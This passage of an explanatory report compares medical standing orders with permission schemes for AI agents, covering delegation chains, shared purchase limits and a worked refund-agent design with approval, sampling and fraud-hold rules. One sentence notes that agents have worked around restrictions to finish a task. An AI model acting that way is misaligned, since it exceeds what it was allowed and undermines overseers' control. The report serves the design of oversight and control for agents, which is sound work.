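4. When the last agent makes a request, a program checks every token in the chain, starting with the newest. It checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has canceled the token.

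If A₀ is the first agent's set of permissions, and A₁ and A₂ are those of the next two agents, the chain is valid only when

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

The program checks for cancellation at every step, so canceling one token also stops all the agents further down that chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds other limits, such as allowing an action only in a certain region or only after several people approve it.

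Narrowing each agent's permissions does not control their total effect. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item. It starts two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both chains satisfy the formula, but the user may end up with two items. The agents need a shared count:

items bought + items reserved ≤ 1

Each agent has to reserve the item before buying it, and the program must check the count and make the reservation in one indivisible step so that two agents cannot both take the last one.

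If the connection fails and a shop does not reply, the purchase may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same reference number, so the shop can ignore the duplicate. An agent might rewrite the order or try a different shop, which would not recognize it as a repeat. Until someone finds out what happened, the program should count the item as possibly bought.

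Payment companies have started to build parts of this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to a particular transaction's contents, so an agent cannot use it for a different purchase. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants verify an agent's identity. *Provable Authority* proposes its own system, which reserves part of a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential.

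Software is better than medicine at ensuring that authority only shrinks as it passes from one delegate to the next, but worse at ensuring that the new delegate can do the work. Manitoba requires the colleague to be competent, whereas AgentCap's rule checks only the agent's type, and an agent of the right type may never have done the task. A company could add a list of agents that have passed tests for each task. These designs are new, and *Authorization Architectures* cautions that their agreement on the main principles comes from a small number of early sources. For now, many companies could forbid their agents to delegate anything irreversible, much as a Patient Group Direction requires the named professional to give the vaccine personally.

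### The threat of losing a license

Vanderberg had been a paramedic for 35 years but had not worked as one since 2019. The tribunal intended its reprimand partly for other paramedics, who can see what happened to him. A physician who signs a standing order relies on medics' fear of such punishment and on the shame most would feel if they harmed a patient.

Telling employees that their unauthorized access has been noticed can be enough to stop most of them from repeating it. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large hospital who had opened patients' records without a work reason. On the night of the access, the hospital emailed about half of them to say that it had identified the access and that this was a privacy violation. Over the seven-month study, 4 of the 219 people who got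 the email did it again (2%), compared with 90 of the 225 who did not get it (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the study ended. The difference is very large, although the result comes from only one hospital.

A similar message to an agent might change what it does next, because the agent reads the message along with its other instructions. But if the company starts a new session without the message, the agent behaves as if it had never received one. The developer can train the model to respect limits, which changes every copy at once, but training does not reliably carry over to situations unlike those it covered. Demoting one agent also does not deter the others.

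AI agents lack some of the motives that lead people to misuse their access. In the hospital study, employees who did not get the email committed 326 repeat violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as the first time. This suggests personal curiosity about a relative, a colleague or a neighbor. An agent has no such relationships, and it will not steal ketamine to use or sell. *Bounded Agents* describes agents as having permissions but "no independent intent." They can still do harm, since agents have worked around restrictions just to finish a task.

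The company and the developer can still lose money or customers, so they have reasons to build the agent carefully. But those penalties come long after the act and don't deter the agent itself. The medical model therefore fails wherever it depends on the medic's own restraint. Where a physician would rely on a medic's conscience, as with keeping honest drug records, the company has to enforce the rule with software, give the job to a person or keep checking the agent's work.

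### What nobody thinks to test

NASEMSO's *Scope of Practice Model Decision-Making Framework for Emergency Medical Services* (2018), from the association of state emergency medical officials, notes that certification exams in health care usually test for the minimum competence needed for safe care. The exams can be short because candidates already share so much everyday knowledge. Examiners don't check whether a paramedic knows that a frightened child may not answer questions, or that an ambulance should not park on a railway line. NASEMSO's definition of education covers this kind of knowledge, since it includes everything that people have learned throughout their lives.

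This shared background has gaps. Vanderberg had decades of experience and still misread what he saw during a birth, which paramedics rarely handle. But other paramedics would understand how he made the mistake, and a medical director can predict that rarely practiced skills will be weak. An agent's weaknesses are harder to predict because it may do very difficult work well and then fail at something that seems easy to a person.

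Suppose a company tests an agent on 500 hotel bookings, and it gets all of them right. A guest then writes that her flight lands at 1 a.m. on 4 May and she wants to go straight to bed. An experienced clerk would book the room from 3 May, because hotel rooms are usually unavailable until the afternoon. The agent might book it from 4 May, leaving her without a room until that afternoon. If none of the 500 tests involved an arrival after midnight, the company could not tell from the perfect score whether the agent would get this booking right.

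Rating an agent by comparison with a job can hide such gaps. In the ExxonMobil framework, Zheng and colleagues liken a system at capability level C3 to a junior operator and one at C5 to a plant manager. The comparison makes the scale easy to use, and they wanted legal and risk reviewers to understand it. But a manager who hears "junior operator" may expect the agent to have all of a junior operator's other abilities, such as the judgment to report a strange smell.

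A company can partly fix this by asking experienced staff to list the odd cases they handle without thinking, and testing the agent on those too. It could then let the hotel agent handle only the kinds of booking it was tested on and got right, and have the program send arrivals between midnight and 6 a.m. to a clerk. The list will never be complete, because people find it hard to notice knowledge they have never had to explain. A new agent therefore needs narrower permissions than a new employee with the same test score.

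## A worked permission scheme for a customer refund agent

A fictional online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day and wants an AI agent to handle most of them. The figures are illustrative, and a real company would need to substitute numbers from its own records. Of the 1,000 requests, 940 are for $50 or less and average $25. The other 60 are for larger amounts up to $500. Employees handle anything above $500 without the agent.

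### Five actions

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Standing order, only for the customer making the request | Reading changes nothing, and the limit protects other customers' details |
| Draft a reply | Standing order | No customer sees a draft until an employee sends it |
| Refund up to $50 | Standing order with conditions | These requests are common, and one mistake costs little |
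| Refund more than $50, up to $500 | Prior approval | One mistake can cost ten times as much, and the customer can wait a few hours |
| Close an account | Prohibition | The customer could lose store credit and past receipts, and no refund requires it |

After a small refund, the program that runs the agent's tools sends the customer a fixed message stating the amount. An employee sends every other reply.

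The agent may not refuse a refund, because a review of payments would miss any honest customers the agent turned away. If a request does not meet the conditions, the agent drafts a reply and passes the case to a supervisor. The agent can report an account it suspects of fraud, but an employee decides whether to close it.

### The order for small refunds

The customer service manager signs this order, which has the same parts as a medical one:

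| Part | Refunds of $50 or less, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | The refund agent, running the model and instructions that passed the retailer's test |
| Which requests qualify | The customer has signed in, and the item arrived within the past 30 days. Either the warehouse has the item back, or a photograph shows that it is broken or wrong |
| Exclusions | Gift cards, items the retailer has already refunded, accounts whose password or email address changed in the past week, and any request that mentions an injury |
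| Act and amount | Refund the price paid, to the card that paid it |
| Maximum | $50 per purchase, two refunds per customer in 90 days, and $30,000 a day for all copies of the agent together |
| When to call | A request fails a condition or exceeds a limit, the records conflict, the customer asks for a person, a tool refuses the agent access, or the agent is unsure |
| What to record | The evidence, the reason, the amount, and the versions of the order and the model |
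| Who approved it | The customer service manager, by name, on 1 March |
| When it expires | 1 September, or earlier if the model, instructions or tools change |

The program can check the dates, amounts, card and number of earlier refunds without the AI model. The model has to judge what a photograph shows and whether a message mentions an injury. The limit per purchase stops a customer from splitting a $200 claim into four small ones. Ordinary small refunds come to about $23,000 a day, so the daily limit leaves room for a busy day.

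The manager also needs the authority to give such refunds personally. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

### Eighty calls a day

The program holds all 60 larger refunds for approval. About 20 of the small requests also meet one of the standing order's criteria for calling a supervisor, which brings the total to 80 calls. At three minutes each, the calls take a supervisor four hours. The agent pays the other 920 refunds under the standing order.

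The workload depends heavily on how the manager words the exclusions. If the exclusions caught 5% of small requests instead of about 2%, there would be 107 calls, taking more than five hours. The retailer should test the standing order on last month's requests before anyone signs it.

A typical call might read: "Refund $180 to the original card for a coffee machine that arrived cracked. This exceeds the $50 limit. The customer has had one other refund in two years. Waiting until tomorrow would do little harm." The supervisor can open the photograph and the full record from the same screen.

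IMDA recommends keeping such requests short while making the risk clear. To detect approval fatigue, it also recommends tracking how often supervisors reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If a supervisor usually rejects 4 of the 80 calls a day, a week with no rejections would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a customer service agent that writes emails. The agent's settings specify who must approve what, when, and through which channel. A language model decides whether the "when" condition has been met. That is reasonable for a condition such as "after the email is ready," but the refund scheme uses ordinary software to check the $50 limit because a customer's message cannot mislead it.

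### What the test and the sample can detect

Before the order takes effect, the agent recommends a decision on 100 small requests a day for ten days. An employee spends 50 hours approving or rejecting these recommendations. The agent passes if it makes at most two serious errors in the 1,000 cases. A serious error is recommending a refund that the order does not allow, or getting the amount or recipient wrong.

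| True rate of serious errors | Wrong refunds a day after promotion | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 92% |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 1% | 9.2 | 0.3% |

An agent with a 1% error rate almost always fails the test. One with a 0.5% error rate is more likely to pass, but its mistakes would cost only about $115 a day. These figures are for reviewers who catch every error. If they caught only 70%, the 0.5% agent's chance of passing would rise to 32%, so the retailer should also test its reviewers with planted errors.

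After the agent is promoted, a finance employee checks a random 5% of the refunds it pays. That is 46 refunds a day, which takes 2.3 hours. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the sample would have a 91% chance of including at least one error on the first day. At a steady 0.5%, the sample would include an error about every four days, by which time the agent would have made about 20 errors costing $500. A fault that affected one refund a day would take 20 days to appear in the sample, on average.

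If the agent does well, the manager may want to let it pay refunds of up to $500 too. Collecting 1,000 of these larger cases would take 17 days. With an error rate of 0.5% and an average refund of $200, mistakes would cost about $60 a day. On these figures, promotion looks well worth it, because a supervisor would otherwise spend three hours a day approving these refunds.

But the test would measure errors among customers who applied while a person was checking every large refund. Once people learn that a photograph alone can get them $500, more may send false claims. The manager should raise the limit to $100 first and see whether claims between $50 and $100 increase.

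### Three events

| Event | Within the hour | Within the day | Within the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model | The old version keeps its permissions, and the new one may not pay anyone | The new version processes the same requests without paying | The new version gets the permission if it passes the test and the manager signs again |
| False photographs deceive every copy | The program holds refunds for the affected product from every copy | The agent may refund that product only after the warehouse receives it | The manager signs a revised order with a check on photographs |
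| No supervisor answers | Larger refunds wait, and small ones continue | If nobody has reviewed the sample either, the agent may refund only returned items | Normal permissions return once someone has reviewed the backlog |

The model update is easy to manage if the developer keeps the old version available. Reviewers check 100 of the new version's decisions a day for ten days, and customers notice nothing. If the developer replaced the old version without notice, the order would lapse immediately and every refund would need approval, which would take 50 hours a day, more than six people's work. The retailer's contract should guarantee access to the old version for at least two weeks after a new one comes out.

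The fraud begins when somebody posts a convincing picture of a popular $40 lamp with a crack in it. Buyers whose lamps are fine start sending altered copies of it, and false claims reach ten an hour. The program counts photograph claims for each product and holds them after five in an hour, so the retailer loses about $200 before the hold begins. The daily limit alone would have taken about 22 hours to stop the payments, and the false claims would have cost about $8,800 by then. It would also have stopped honest customers' refunds.

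Reviewing the held claims takes half of every hour, so the manager soon requires customers to return the lamp. The new requirement only narrows the standing order, so the agent does not need another test. An employee searches the logs for earlier claims with similar pictures and decides what to do about those accounts.

Sampled review might not have caught the fraud, because the finance employee, like Doctronic's reviewers in Utah, sees only what the AI saw. The revised order therefore requires a random 5% of customers who send photographs to return the item, at the retailer's expense, before they get a refund. Five false claims a day spread across many products would not trigger the hourly count, but about one every four days would be selected for return, and the customer could not send back an item in the condition shown.

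When a supervisor doesn't answer, the program tries a second one and tells the customer that an employee will decide later. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. If nobody answers for a full day, 80 requests will be waiting, which is four hours of work. The program's permissions don't widen while requests wait, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the calls.

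Small refunds can continue without a supervisor, but the manager approved them on the understanding that someone would check a sample. If half of the 920 small refunds are based on photographs, pausing those adds 460 requests a day to the queue, or 23 hours of work. Training a second reviewer would cost the retailer much less than pausing these refunds often.

### Permission settings in current products

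IMDA's guidance includes case studies of products that already control agents in similar ways. The case studies describe how the controls work but give little evidence of how often they prevent harm.

Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to change them, which lasts for one session. Approval to run a command on the user's computer can be permanent for a project, though CodeBuddy may ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. Like the hourly count of lamp claims, this check is useful because an action that was safe yesterday may be dangerous today. But a permanent approval, unlike the refund order, has no expiry date.

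Dayos, a company that sells workplace automation, sorts requests to its own IT staff into three tiers based on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

A Dayos reviewer checks some of the automated requests every two weeks. In that time, the refund agent would pay about 12,900 refunds worth about $322,000 in total. Dayos argues that it can correct any mistake in its automated tier without lasting damage. This may be too optimistic, because the tier includes password resets, and an impostor who obtained one could copy files long before the next review.

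Terminal 3, a data privacy company, has the closest equivalent to a standing order. Before its payroll agent runs each month, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks and logs any action outside those terms. It also withholds salaries and bank details from the agent, which receives only reference codes. The retailer could withhold card numbers in the same way, since its agent only needs to request a refund to the original card.

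Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Such controls could enforce the refund order, but the retailer would still have to choose the $50 limit.

### Official guidance

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and expanded it in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

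The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. If the retailer applied this to every refund, approvals would take 50 hours a day. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, as in the refund scheme. It warns that agents with different goals can conflict, for example when one offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another blocks large refunds to protect revenue. The retailer avoids this by making one manager responsible for the order and having one program enforce it.

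IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and reviewing them when the model changes. It leaves each company to decide how many cases to check and how many errors to accept. This makes sense for guidance that covers everything from meeting notes to payroll, but a company could follow it and still promote an agent after a few good results.

American guidance is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, the agency asked companies how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to link each of its actions to a person's approval. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In November,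 NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate solutions.

Companies can already use part of the approach. NIST notes that narrowly limited digital credentials exist, but that broad access based on job roles remains common. If the retailer gave its agent the same access as a customer service employee, the agent might also be able to change delivery addresses. A credential for one refund, to one card and up to a set amount, would prevent that. It would also help an investigator work out which copy of the agent made a payment and under whose authority, but it wouldn't show whether the lamp was broken.

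An outside body might eventually test agents before companies buy them. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* so that other developers and agents would know how an agent behaves. A certificate could help the retailer choose an agent, but the manager would still need to test it on the retailer's own refunds.

### What the scheme costs

The medical model adds a pass mark, a named person who answers for the order and a date when it lapses. It also makes the company plan how it will take permissions back before it grants them. These additions take staff time:

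| Work | Hours a day |
|---|---|
| Answering 80 calls | 4.0 |
| Reviewing 46 sampled refunds | 2.3 |
| Retesting, if a new model arrives every 60 days | 0.8 |
| Total | 7.1 |

This comes to about 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job, compared with 50 hours a day to approve every refund. The total excludes time spent writing the order, investigating fraud and keeping a second supervisor available.

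A small shop would gain much less. With 20 requests a day, the test would take 50 of the 60 days between models. The shop would probably do better to approve every refund itself, which would take only an hour a day.

After several good months, the large retailer could reduce the sample from 5% to 2%. Reviewers would then check 18 refunds a day instead of 46, saving almost an hour and a half. But the chance of noticing a jump to a 5% error rate on the first day would fall from 91% to 60%. With a 5% error rate, the agent would waste about $1,150 a day, so the manager should make the change only if the retailer can afford to discover the problem a day or two later.
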